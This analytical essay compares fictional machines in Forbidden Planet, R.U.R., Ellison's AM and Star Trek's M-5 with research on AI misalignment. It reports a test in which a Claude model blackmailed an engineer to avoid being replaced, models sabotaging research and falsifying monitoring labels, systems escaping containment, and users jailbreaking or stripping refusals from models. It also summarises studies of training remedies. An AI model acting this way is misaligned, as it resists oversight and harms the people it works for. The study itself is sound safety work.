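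Gibson's version leaves out the id. Neither the Krell nor Morbius asked for anything destructive, so a machine that acted only on requests would not have killed them. A person who asks an AI system to design a weapon is much closer to Wiener's sorcerer, who uses great powers for base purposes, and a system that follows an order too literally is closer to "The Monkey's Paw".

### The Krell and the silence of space

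Peck also connects AI to the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950, "Where is everybody?" The galaxy probably has a vast number of habitable planets, yet nobody has detected any sign of an alien civilisation. One proposed solution is that civilisations become able to destroy themselves long before they master interstellar travel or communication, and that they always do so. Peck says the idea first arose from nuclear weapons, and he thinks AI could also destroy a civilisation, leaving only a self-sustaining machine behind.

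The Krell are an awkward example, though. In the speech by Morbius that Harris quotes, they had visited Earth long before human beings existed and had taken specimens home, so they had already passed the stage at which, on Peck's hypothesis, civilisations die. A civilisation that had reached other planets might also have left settlements there that would survive a disaster at home.

Another difficulty with using AI to explain the silence is that a superintelligence with its own aims might spread through space after killing its makers and be at least as easy to detect as they were. The explanation works better if the machine stops once its users are dead, as the Krell machine did. It therefore suits Peck's picture of a machine that multiplies its users' impulses better than the more familiar fear of a machine that takes over. The silence is still weak evidence for either, because it is equally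 compatible with life being very rare.

Harris had a different explanation for empty planets. In Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), travellers emerge from suspended time to find everyone on Earth gone, with hints that people have moved on to some other kind of mental life. Harris thought that superintelligent beings might be alive but not want to talk to us. He suggested they might even quarantine less advanced civilisations in case one of them produced a dangerous superintelligence. He also pointed out that the characters in *Forbidden Planet* only presume they know what happened to the Krell, since nobody was there to see it.

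Harris also gave a more practical reason: authors find it almost impossible to write convincingly about characters vastly cleverer than themselves, so they set their stories after such beings have left. (This plot is more common in books than in films. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Back to the Forbidden Planet* found no other film in its survey in which people meet a dead, advanced civilisation through the ruins of its technology.) If Harris is right, the Krell are extinct partly because Hume could not have written dialogue for them, and their extinction is not evidence about how civilisations end.

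### Where the fault lies

These writers place the blame differently, and a made-up case may help show why the difference matters. A man whose business partner has cheated him tells an AI agent (a system that can carry out a multi-step task by itself) to get his money back, whatever it takes. He believes he only wants the money, but part of him would love to see the partner ruined. The agent breaks into the partner's accounts and empties them. The company that made the agent had released it early to beat a rival, skipping a test that would have shown it would do such things.

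Shackell would presumably start with the man's desire for revenge, Gibson with the man's reckless instruction, Peck with the race between the companies, and Harris with the lack of a rule against breaking into accounts. They could all be right, since removing any one of these causes might have prevented the theft. It is more useful to ask which of them people can change.

Shackell doubts that regulation is the whole question and asks people to look at what they want from AI. But unconscious desire looks like the least promising place to start, and Forbidden Planet gives little reason to think that self-examination would be enough. The Krell had been sane for a million years when their own unconscious desires destroyed them. When Morbius learns the truth about himself, his first response is to admit that he cannot stop his evil self.

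More can be done if the fault is deliberate or careless misuse. TWiT lists alignment work, so that AI systems resist harmful prompts, and better training and supervision for the people who use them. According to the summary, Gibson also doubts that attempts to ban AI would help without rules on how and why it is used, and by whom. These are sensible precautions against a person who makes a harmful request, but they would not have helped the Krell, who never made one.

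A remedy for commercial rivalry has to bind every competitor, because a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Peck asks for guardrails without saying who should impose them. Muzio told Conway that the only preventive measure was to limit the further development of advanced chips, and admitted that chipmakers would not like it. His proposal would work whatever people's motives are, but it would also hold back every harmless use of the chips and leave existing systems as dangerous as before. The film doesn't support blaming rivalry, since the Krell built one machine together and had no competitor to hurry them.

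The film is best read as a warning about missing safeguards, since a version of Robby's rule could have saved the Krell. Harris objects that a self-modifying machine may get around any rule. The Krell machine repairs itself but never changes its purpose, so the objection does not apply to it. The objection may well apply to future AI systems, and if so, a rule like Robby's might not make them safe.

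Peck ends with what he calls Morbius's warning, that humanity is not yet ready to receive such limitless power. Morbius is a strange authority to choose, because he says this to explain why he should keep control of the machine himself, and his own unconscious has already used it to kill nearly everyone who came with him on the *Bellerophon*.

### How far the Krell machine resembles current AI

The most important difference is that the Krell machine acted on electrical impulses in the brain, while a language model acts on text that somebody has chosen to send and on habits it acquired in training. Most angry thoughts never become instructions, so the cause of the Krell's extinction is largely absent. It is also unlikely to appear soon by accident, since Harris argued that connecting a brain directly to a computer would be very hard. But people do type things in anger, and training can pick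 up wishes that nobody would state. If a company trains a model to give the answers that users like best, the model may learn to flatter them, although few users would ask for flattery. This does resemble the Krell machine, but flattery is much less dangerous to users than the machine was to the Krell.

Current systems can also refuse, which makes them more like Robby, who would not shoot Adams when Morbius told him to. But users can sometimes talk current systems out of refusing, which nobody can do with Robby. Gibson and Laporte devoted part of an episode in July 2026 to ways of bypassing the safeguards of Claude and ChatGPT. In October they discussed how people had "abliterated" GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, by altering it to remove its learned tendency to refuse. The companies themselves have versions without safeguards, which according to TWiT will respond to almost any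 prompt. A refusal therefore protects people only from users who have the safeguarded version and don't know how to bypass the safeguards.

Ownership is also different. Every Krell had the full power of the machine, whereas a few companies own the most capable AI systems today and can limit what customers do, keep records and close accounts. These controls should make one person's rage less likely to cause a catastrophe. But they put the companies in something like Morbius's position, since the companies decide how much of the power other people may have. Harris asked whether any person or government would be safe with the power that the Krell machine gave. Neither shared nor sole access is safe in the film, where the Krell died from sharing the power and Morbius became a murderer after gaining it alone. Models that anyone can download recreate some of the Krell's problem, though they are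 much less powerful than a machine that can make anything.

The Krell machine also carried out wishes without anyone's help. Someone who gets a recipe for a pathogen from an AI system still needs materials, equipment and some skill to make it, and a supplier or colleague may notice at each stage. Cyberattacks are closer to the film, because an AI system can carry out much of the work itself. In October 2026 Gibson and Laporte reported that people had used Claude to attack South Korean banks. Gibson had already spent a June episode, TWiT's *The Malicious Use of AI* (2026), on what Anthropic, Claude's maker, had learned from years of such abuse.

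Current AI agents can do harm that nobody wished for, a danger with no counterpart in the film. The Krell machine hurts people only when a mind on the planet wishes them harm. Gibson and Laporte reported that in July 2026 a system OpenAI was testing internally escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Presumably nobody at OpenAI wished Hugging Face harm. By September the podcast was reporting four such escapes for Anthropic and more than ten for OpenAI, in the same episode that preferred the Krell to Skynet.

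The escapes show that Gibson's contrast between dangerous people and dangerous machines is incomplete, but not that Skynet is the better model. A system can break into a computer to complete a task without aiming to rule the world, and following an instruction too literally, as Gibson says, would explain the break-in. Gibson seems to have felt some pressure on this point. Three weeks after the Krell episode, in "An Alien Mind", he examined the difficulty of aligning more intelligent systems, and a week later he addressed complaints from listeners who thought he was playing down the dangers of AI.

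### What the film predicted

The dates in the film's opening narration are about space travel. The narration puts the first Moon landing in the last decade of the 21st century, more than 120 years after the actual landing, and has people reaching the other planets by 2200. The film's makers were not trying to describe the future of computing. According to Inverse's *70 Years Ago, Forbidden Planet, Flaws and All, Changed Sci-Fi Forever* (2026), Block and Adler's original story was about a mission to Mercury and a fight with an ape-beast, and Hume's rewrite added the more intellectual material.

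Several parallels that later writers found are not in the film. It contains no companies, so it cannot have foreseen a race between them. The machine answers no questions and never shows intelligence of its own, so Muzio's comparison with Google is rather loose, and his description of it as a forecast of superhuman machines is even looser. (The educator does raise a person's intelligence, but that is a different idea.) Data centres resemble the machine in size and electricity use, but so do other industrial sites such as aluminium smelters. Harris wrote that the Krell machine was "trying to be born" and found it fitting that an early home computer kit, sold from late 1974, was called the Altair, although by his own account the name came from *Star Trek*.

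People have compared the machine in Forbidden Planet to nuclear weapons, nanotechnology, the internet and language models, usually choosing whichever was causing the most alarm at the time. The comparison fits all of them to some extent because each gives people more power without making them kinder. Someone worried about gene editing could probably make the same comparison. So the film's general resemblance to AI is not much of a prediction.

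Hume's more specific idea was that a machine that carries out people's wishes has to distinguish the wishes they would stand by from those they would disown, and that its builders might overlook this because they thought too well of themselves. In 1956 nobody had built a machine that could fail in this way. The idea does not depend on brain waves, matter created from nothing or 9,200 reactors, and an engineer can apply it to any system that learns what people want from what they do. Of the writers who have connected the film with AI, Harris came closest to this idea in his paragraph on the impulse-driven economy, more than twenty years before the anniversary.

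## R.U.R. (1920): robots that learned killing from human history

Unlike the Krell machine, the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* become hostile themselves and kill every human but one. When the survivor asks why, their leader tells him to read history.

In 1920 no machine could learn from books. Language models now learn from enormous quantities of human writing, so researchers can test part of Čapek's idea by changing a model's training text and seeing how it then behaves.

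### Workers, soldiers and a librarian

Čapek's robots are made of flesh. A scientist named Rossum discovers a substance that behaves like living matter, and a younger Rossum, an engineer, uses it to make simplified people, leaving out everything that doesn't help them work. Their name comes from *robota*, the Czech word for forced labour, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own*. In Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), a factory sells the robots for $150 each, including clothes.

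At this stage the robots can memorise anything but have no desires. Domin, the factory's manager, lets missionaries and anarchists preach to them because the words have no effect. Occasionally a robot throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this a mechanical breakdown and send the robot to the stamping mill, which grinds it to powder. Helena Glory, a visitor who wants to liberate the robots, thinks it is a sign of a soul. She marries Domin and stays at the factory.

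Over the next ten years, people teach the robots to kill. When workers in America revolt and smash the robots, other people give the robots guns to use against the workers, and governments then turn robots into soldiers. One newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders. This is clearly misuse, and it happens before the robots rebel.

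Helena also wants the robots to be more like people. At her request, Gall, the factory's head of physiology, secretly alters a few hundred of them, chiefly their "irritability". One of these, Radius, has a better brain than any human, and Helena puts him in the library so that he can read everything and prove that robots are people's equals. Instead, he smashes the statues and tells her, "I want to be master over people." Gall examines him, finds his heart fluttering with fear like a human's, and doubts that he is still a robot. When Helena wonders whether the hatred also makes these robots more human, Gall answers that this too is "progress".

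The robots then organise across the world and issue a leaflet with orders to kill all mankind, spare the factories and go back to work. They let only Alquist, a builder, live, because he works with his hands as they do. But Helena has burned Rossum's formula, and the robots cannot make more of themselves without it. A year later Radius comes to Alquist for help, and Alquist asks why they destroyed everyone. In Selver and Playfair's version, Radius replies, "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings. Read history."

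### Whether history taught them

The managers argue over their own explanations for the revolt while the robots surround the house. Gall blames the alterations he made to the robots. Busman, who keeps the accounts, objects that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones, and blames the number the factory has sold. Gall also says it was criminal of Europe to teach robots to fight. Alquist blames everyone at the factory, himself included, for destroying mankind in pursuit of profit and progress.

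Čapek doesn't settle the argument, but several of these causes could work together. Busman's arithmetic shows that Gall's alterations cannot directly explain what most of the robots do. But a few hundred leaders might be enough if the millions who follow them already know how to shoot. Radius could have taken the idea from the library, and his followers could have learned to shoot in the armies. Without Gall's alterations, Radius might have memorised every book and still wanted nothing, as Domin expected of a robot.

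Radius's own explanation deserves some suspicion. He gives it a year after the event, to a man whose help he needs, and it excuses him. (The translation raises another doubt. According to Seton Hill University's *RUR*, Selver merged two robot characters into one. A later translation has a robot called Damon, who is missing from Selver's cast, so the robot in the library and the robot who cites history may have been different characters in Czech.)

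His argument is also flawed. History includes people who refused to take part in its slaughters, and a robot who had read everything would have read about them. The record gives a reason to kill only to someone who has already decided to copy the killers. At the end of the play, two other robots, Primus and a second Helena, become human in a different way, when each offers to die in the other's place.

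Čapek said that men interested him much more than robots did, according to Seton Hill University. John M. Jordan, in The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, quotes him telling the London *Saturday Review* that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands". Čapek called this the comedy of science and explained that the name Rossum meant something like "Mr. Intellectual". Jordan connects the play with Čapek's horror at the mechanical and chemical weapons of the First World War.

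Applied to AI, Jordan's account is a warning about competition and loss of control. Gall says that universities have petitioned for limits on robot production, but the shareholders refuse and governments want more robots for their armies. Even after he learns that a revolt has begun, Domin plans to build a factory in every country and, as a safety measure, make "National Robots" deliberately designed to hate the robots from every other factory. The comparison with an AI arms race does not depend on a theory of how machines learn.

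Radius's line supports a narrower warning, that a machine that learns from the human record may adopt the worst behavior in it. Researchers can test this part.

### What a language model reads

A company usually trains a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, including history books, novels, news reports and arguments about AI. At this point it can continue a speech by a tyrant or a saint, and it has no settled character of its own. In post-training, the company trains it on a much smaller set of conversations and tasks so that it behaves as an assistant. This second stage has to select one character from the many the model can produce and make it consistent.

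Radius read about people and copied them. A language model's training text also covers machines, including HAL, killer robots and researchers' descriptions of how an AI system might deceive its makers. Once a company tells the model that it is an AI, those passages describe something much more like the model than a history of the Thirty Years' War does. The training text probably includes *R.U.R.* itself, since the full play is free online.

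There are two versions of the idea to test. A machine could learn violence from what people have done, as in Čapek's play, or it could learn how an AI behaves from what people have written about AI, which is the version most researchers have studied.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

*Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, May 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. In one version, the model's goal is to serve American interests. It learns from company emails that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can threaten to expose him or accept being replaced.

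Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the exercise was meant to produce something vivid enough to make policymakers feel the risk. Its designers therefore had a reason to make the test read like a thriller, and that may have affected the result.

A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. They had considered whether some part of the training had accidentally rewarded this conduct, but came to think it had left a gap instead. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the test the model worked by itself with email and other tools. They argue that, with little to guide it, the model treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. They thought it had most likely learned those expectations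 from science fiction.

The press shortened this explanation. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, reported that Anthropic believed fictional stories online were the cause. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's own wording, "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That wording covers much besides fiction, and Kutasov and colleagues put at least as much weight on the gap in Anthropic's training.

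Their evidence about names is suggestive. In a related test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. The temptation was the same, so the model's behaviour depended partly on which character it took itself to be playing. But this doesn't show where the worse character came from. A model might also work out, without having read about HAL, that it cannot serve American interests once Kyle has wiped it. In the transcripts that Kutasov and colleagues print, a model that chooses blackmail reasons this way.

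### What changed the behaviour

If expectations from fiction were part of the problem, better fiction might help. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write stories about AI systems that behave in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. The stories were plainly fictional and not about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens (words and word fragments) of them significantly reduced harmful choices in the tests. Training on a larger set, which mixed stories of this kind with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

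The mixture makes it hard to say how much the stories contributed. In another comparison, the researchers added about 12,000 stories to their existing documents. These stories described the AI's inner life as well as its actions, and many were about everyday events such as a difficult conversation. Adding them reduced blackmail and similar conduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the emphasis on good mental health mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked as well.

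None of this shows that bad stories caused the blackmail. A boy may stop stealing apples after he hears stories about honest children, but it doesn't follow that stories about thieves made him start.

The most efficient remedy was training on examples of ethical advice, not fiction. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a temptation much like the one in the test. Averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime), the rate of harmful choices fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values. The researchers then tried conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. These worked as well as the best examples of resisting temptation, with one twenty-eighth of the data.

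In Anthropic's experiments, examples of good conduct had much less effect alone than when they came with reasons. This bears on Helena's plan for Radius, because she gave him everything to read and assumed he would draw the right conclusions. Čapek never shows anyone discussing the books with him.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96% of cases, but no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has done so in this test. Two of the later models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, had trained on scenarios resembling the test, so their perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed case studies of leading models from several developers still sabotaging code, assisting fraud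 and falsifying labels used to monitor AI.

### Four models with different reading

A better test of whether bad stories do harm would both remove them from the training data and add more. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this by comparing four versions of a small model, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained on roughly 550 billion tokens.

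One version was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. The filter removed about 9% of the pretraining text. The remaining two versions were trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. Language models wrote these documents in many forms, including research papers, news articles, science fiction and summaries of film plots.

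The researchers then gave every version 4,174 questions, each with a dilemma and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over to new situations.

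| What the model read | Harmful choices, situations covered by the synthetic documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

With two options, a model that answered at random would make the harmful choice half the time. So would a model that always picked the first option, because the researchers gave the options in both orders. The 51% in the third row is therefore about chance level, and the extra documents about bad AI made no difference in the new situations. Perhaps ordinary web text already contains as much of this material as a small model can learn from.

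Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, of 14 and 18 percentage points. This is the best evidence here that what people write about AI can make a model behave worse, but there is another possible explanation. A model trained on almost no text about AI may not understand why an AI would try to avoid a shutdown, and may simply pick the option that sounds nicer. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model probably lacked that understanding.

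The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and that effect carried over to situations they hadn't covered. Many of these documents described an AI that considers the harmful action and decides against it. This resembles Anthropic's finding about reasons, although the two groups used very different models and tests.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this is due to fiction. The filter removed technical papers and news along with the novels, and the synthetic documents mixed all these forms together. The models were also far too small to carry out a blackmail plot, so the researchers measured which of two actions a model picked, not what it would do with an email account. Each training run used about 20,000 hours of high-end AI chip time, so they couldn't repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

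Still, the table is relevant to Radius. The filter targeted text about machines and left in human wars and massacres, so all four versions were trained on plenty of human history, including the one that made the harmful choice only 6% to 9% of the time. Training on accounts of slaughter is therefore not enough to make a model choose domination. To find out whether it makes any difference, someone would have to train a model on a historical record with the wars removed, which neither group did.

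### Learning from a job

Most robot soldiers presumably never entered a library, but people had been ordering them to shoot for years. If that training made them hostile to everybody, Gall was right to blame Europe for it.

Language models can generalise in something like this way. In a 2025 study that later appeared in *Nature*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write computer code with security holes without telling the user. The models then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and some answers said that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team called this effect emergent misalignment. As Tice and colleagues summarise it, an otherwise well-behaved model may become broadly misaligned after training on narrowly unsafe data.

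The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but writing it no longer betrayed the user. So the models seem to have learned less about code than about the kind of character that would secretly sabotage someone who trusted it.

Researchers at OpenAI found support for this explanation later in 2025. Inside a model, they found several patterns of activity that grew stronger after such training and corresponded to personas, or types of character. The most important one was strongly active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a model's answers worse, and suppressing it made them better.

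This is the closest match in current research to what happens in *R.U.R.*, and it involves the part of the play that Radius leaves out. In both, people give a machine a narrow, harmful job, and it becomes hostile in general. The match is imperfect because the robot soldiers kill openly and on orders, which in one respect is more like the security class than the secret sabotage. But their orders included killing civilians, and it is hard to imagine a wholesome character who would do that.

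Pretraining a model on documents about well-behaved AI does not seem to protect it from this. Tice and colleagues tested whether their documents of this kind would prevent emergent misalignment, and found that they did not. A company that filled its model's pretraining with such documents would still need to be careful about the tasks it later trained the model to do.

### Warnings as training data

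If models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI, a warning about AI might help cause what it warns of. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term they credit to the AI researcher Alex Turner, who wrote about it in 2025. The problem applies to research as well as fiction, because a model may be trained on both *R.U.R.* and a paper that explains in detail how an AI might fake obedience during training. The people most worried about AI have probably written more descriptions of AI misbehaving than anyone else.

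No single story is likely to matter much. The synthetic documents about bad AI came to about 5 billion tokens in the main stage of pretraining, equivalent to about 150,000 plays of 25,000 words (roughly 33,000 tokens) each. Adding these documents raised harmful choices by only 6 points in one set of questions and not at all in the other. The combined effect of everything people have written about AI is a stronger reason for worry.

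The evidence is mixed on whether post-training, which comes last, can undo the damage. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, it did not erase the effect of earlier training data. They gave all four versions identical post-training and then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The version trained on ordinary web text still made the harmful choice in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for the version also trained on text about well-behaved AI.

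But the version trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad conduct may make it easier to train out of a model, because the later training has a clearer target. This is a guess, and some of the harm did last when the bad documents came near the end of pretraining. If the guess is right, though, including the warnings in a model's training data is better than leaving them out, provided that they come early and post-training follows.

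The post-training in this experiment was also fairly simple, and its safety examples dealt mainly with toxic language and dangerous requests, not with deception or power-seeking. Anthropic's results with conversations about ethical dilemmas suggest that the right training can remove nearly all of the bad behaviour that a particular test measures. It is harder to establish whether such training removes the underlying tendency, as Sonnet 4.5's conduct outside the test showed.

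Developers could instead filter the warnings out. In the experiment this helped less than adding good examples, and it leaves a model with little information about how AI can go wrong. That would make it a poor assistant to anyone working on AI safety, and it might fail to identify a bad plan. Tice and colleagues would reserve filtering for a few special cases, such as detailed accounts of how researchers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect when it is being watched. Filtering is an even worse answer to Radius, whose complaint was about human history, because a model trained without accounts of massacres could hardly advise anyone on how to prevent one.

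The remaining option is to add stories of good conduct, which people have already begun to produce in bulk. A group called Hyperstition supplied Tice and colleagues with hundreds of thousands of stories about aligned AI for part of their work. The loss in general ability seems modest, at 2 to 4 percentage points on average across seven tests. Developers also don't have to start from scratch, because documents added only in the last 1% of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

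Tice and colleagues point out, however, that anyone who can shape a model's values in this way could also give it bad ones. Domin planned to make robots that hated foreign robots, and this method would have helped him do it.

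## AM (1967) and the M-5 (1968): computers that inherit hostility from their makers

The robots in *R.U.R.* turn hostile only after people put them to work. In two American stories of the late 1960s, the hostility starts earlier, with what the machine is built for or built from. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), three governments build computers to fight a world war and end up with one machine, AM, that hates everybody. In the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), an inventor copies patterns from his own mind into a computer, the M-5, which kills a starship's crew and then condemns itself to death for it.

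AM inherits its hostility from its makers' war. The M-5 takes on the character of one man, including his conscience, which is why somebody can persuade it to stop.

### Where AM's hatred comes from

Ted, who narrates Ellison's story, is one of the last five people alive, all of whom live underground inside AM. Another, Gorrister, explains how this happened in a speech that LitCharts' *God, Humans, and Free Will* quotes. The Cold War became a third world war, which grew so complicated that the Chinese, the Russians and the Americans each built an underground computer to manage it. They kept adding to the computers until the machinery honeycombed the planet. Then AM "woke up and knew who he was", linked itself into a single machine and began feeding in "all the killing data" until almost everyone was dead. It has kept the five alive for 109 years to torture them.

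EBSCO's reference entry *I Have No Mouth and I Must Scream* describes AM as programmed to wage war. That may explain why AM killed people, but not why it kept five survivors and tortured them for a century. The generals on each side wanted to defeat their enemies, and none had asked for torture afterwards.

Ted says AM is hostile because it is trapped. People gave it a mind by accident, but there was nothing it could do with it. "AM could not wander, AM could not wonder, AM could not belong," he says. In a rage, it killed almost the whole human race, but it was still trapped, so it took revenge on the few people it had left alive. Ellison later compared AM to an unloved child whose family ignores it.

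In the same passage, though, Ted says AM has the "innate loathing that all machines had always held" for the soft creatures who built them. If he is right, AM didn't inherit its hatred from its makers, and a computer built to forecast the weather would have hated people just as much. The story would then belong with "Moxon's Master", in which the machine's rage doesn't come from any person. But Ted isn't a very reliable witness, because AM has altered his mind and he believes it hasn't.

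In *Manacle-Forged Minds* (1974), an essay on two computers in science fiction, Ower interprets this loathing as disguised envy. On his reading, AM envies people their bodies, their pleasures and their ability to die, so it starves its prisoners, feeds them filth and rages when four of them escape by dying. Ower also argues that in making AM, humanity projected "an amplified image" of its own fallen nature. His argument is theological, though it closely resembles the idea of a machine amplifying a human drive. He thinks that fallen creatures who play God will make something that shares their faults. This is of little use to an engineer, because it applies equally to every machine that has a mind.

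Ellison's text supports a narrower account. The war gave AM its weapons, its reach and its practice at killing, and confinement made it angry. An angry computer with no weapons would have been a nuisance underground, and a contented one might have fought the war without wanting revenge on anybody. (Ted does notice one trait that AM shares with its makers. As the group crosses a valley of rusting computer banks that AM has discarded from its own body, he remarks that it was as thorough as the people who invented it.)

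Ellison called the story a warning about the misuse of technology, especially military technology, and the war is a clear case of it. AM's revenge is misalignment, but people had already given the machine what it needed for that revenge when they equipped it to fight the war.

### An inventor copies himself

Richard Daystrom, the inventor in "The Ultimate Computer", made his name 25 years earlier with the type of computer starships now use. According to Trekipedia's *The Ultimate Computer (Episode)*, he fears that people now see him as a prodigy who has lost his touch. Memory Alpha, another *Star Trek* encyclopedia, notes that the earlier M-1 to M-4 were "not entirely successful". For the M-5, Daystrom uses his own memory engrams, the programme's term for patterns stored in a brain, so that the machine can reason like a person.

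Starfleet, the service that runs the starships, tests the M-5 on Captain Kirk's ship, the *Enterprise*. Most of the crew leave, and the computer takes over for a war game. It does well at first, but then it destroys an unmanned freighter that has nothing to do with the exercise, and Kirk wants it shut off. Daystrom objects that the machine is still learning, like a child. By then the M-5 has put a force field around itself, and it kills a crewman who tries to cut its power. *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2010) recounts that it also uses a decoy to fool the ship's officers into wasting time disconnecting a circuit it no longer uses.

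When the war game starts, the M-5 treats it as a real attack. It turns the ship's full weaponry on four starships that are only practising and kills everyone aboard one of them, the *Excalibur*.

Kirk persuades Daystrom to reason with the M-5, but Daystrom becomes bitter about his career and breaks down, so Kirk tries it himself. The M-5 tells him that it must survive to protect people. Reactor's *The Ultimate Computer* points out that this is basically a speech Daystrom gave earlier. Kirk replies that the M-5 has committed murder. It says that it can't have, so he tells it to scan the *Excalibur*. It finds nobody alive there, accepts that it is a murderer and shuts itself down.

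### One source for the fault and the remedy

Daystrom cannot bear the M-5 to fail, because that would prove his critics right, and the M-5 will not let anyone switch it off. He also believes that a murderer deserves to die. TrekToday's *The Ultimate Computer* describes Kirk's argument as an appeal to Daystrom's ethical beliefs, which the machine shares. The M-5 got both its insecurity and its conscience from Daystrom's engrams. Someone writing the M-5's rules by hand could have included a ban on murder and left out the need to prove itself, but Daystrom copied himself without separating the good traits from the bad, and nothing in the episode suggests that he knew how to.

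The two traits may be more closely related than that, because both depend on caring a great deal about measuring up. A man indifferent to other people's judgement wouldn't have spent 25 years trying to repeat his early success, but he might also have shrugged off an accusation of murder. This is speculative, though it would explain why Kirk's argument works so quickly, since he is accusing a mind that dreads being found at fault.

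The M-5's conscience has serious limits as a safeguard. It does nothing until several hundred people are dead, because the machine does not recognize its actions as murder until Kirk confronts it with them. Daystrom would have known that a war game was a game, so the M-5 seems to have his feelings without his grasp of the situation. Kirk's argument also depends on knowing whose mind the machine is modeled on and what that man believes.

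The M-5 punishes itself by dropping the *Enterprise*'s shields, which leaves the ship open to a counter-attack while Kirk and his remaining crew are still aboard. TrekCore calls this attempted suicide, but it could easily have killed everyone else on the ship. Two officers disconnect the computer. Kirk keeps the shields down, gambling that Commodore Wesley, who commands the other ships, will not fire on a defenceless vessel, and Wesley holds his fire.

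The crew therefore owe their lives partly to a second person whose judgement was independent of Daystrom's. If Starfleet had already put an M-5 in every ship, every M-5 would have had the same insecurity and might have mistaken the exercise for an attack. Human captains have different faults from one another, so one captain's mercy can make up for another's mistake.

Nobody in Ellison's story can appeal to AM in this way. Its prisoners suffer and beg, but AM wants them to suffer. Their only escape is death, because AM can keep them alive but cannot revive them. Before AM can react, Ted stabs two of his companions with a spear of ice, Ellen kills a third, and Ted kills Ellen. AM then turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that can't harm itself.

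### How readers have used the two stories

Most of the writers who connect the M-5 with AI focus on work. Musings of Middle-Aged Geek's *Star Trek* (2026) relates the episode to the room-sized computers that threatened factory jobs in 1968, and *Star Trek (1966-69)*, a page on a University of Southern California site, compares Kirk's fear for his job with the office workers' fears in the 1957 film *Desk Set*. The same page attributes the killings to Daystrom's unstable emotions. In these readings, the killings result from a malfunction, which is a separate problem from the threat a working computer poses to jobs. Combining the two makes Kirk's position easier to defend, because a computer that had won the war game safely would have been a much stronger argument for replacing captains.

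In CounterPunch's *Star Trek's “The Ultimate Computer” and Today's Fears About AI* (2023), Roger Thompson, a defence researcher who has also taught courses on *Star Trek*, says he thinks the episode predicted that year's alarm about AI, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers and Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in development. Thompson says Musk should watch the episode because it would confirm that his concern about AI might be justified unless there is "an OFF switch".

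But the *Enterprise* does have a way to disconnect the M-5, and the machine stops people from using it. The episode's more specific lesson is that a machine must not control its own off switch. Thompson also agrees with the ship's doctor, McCoy, who says after the rescue that compassion is the one thing no machine ever had. The remark is strange, because the M-5 has just condemned itself for killing people, but McCoy may have a point, given how little thought the computer gave to the people still on board.

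Thompson quotes the *Star Trek* historian Marc Cushman, who says the M-5 differed from other computers that Kirk had destroyed by arguing with them because its failing made it very like a human, "handicapped with both ambition and a confused sense of morality". Of these readings, Cushman's comes closest to describing a fault that passes from a maker to a machine.

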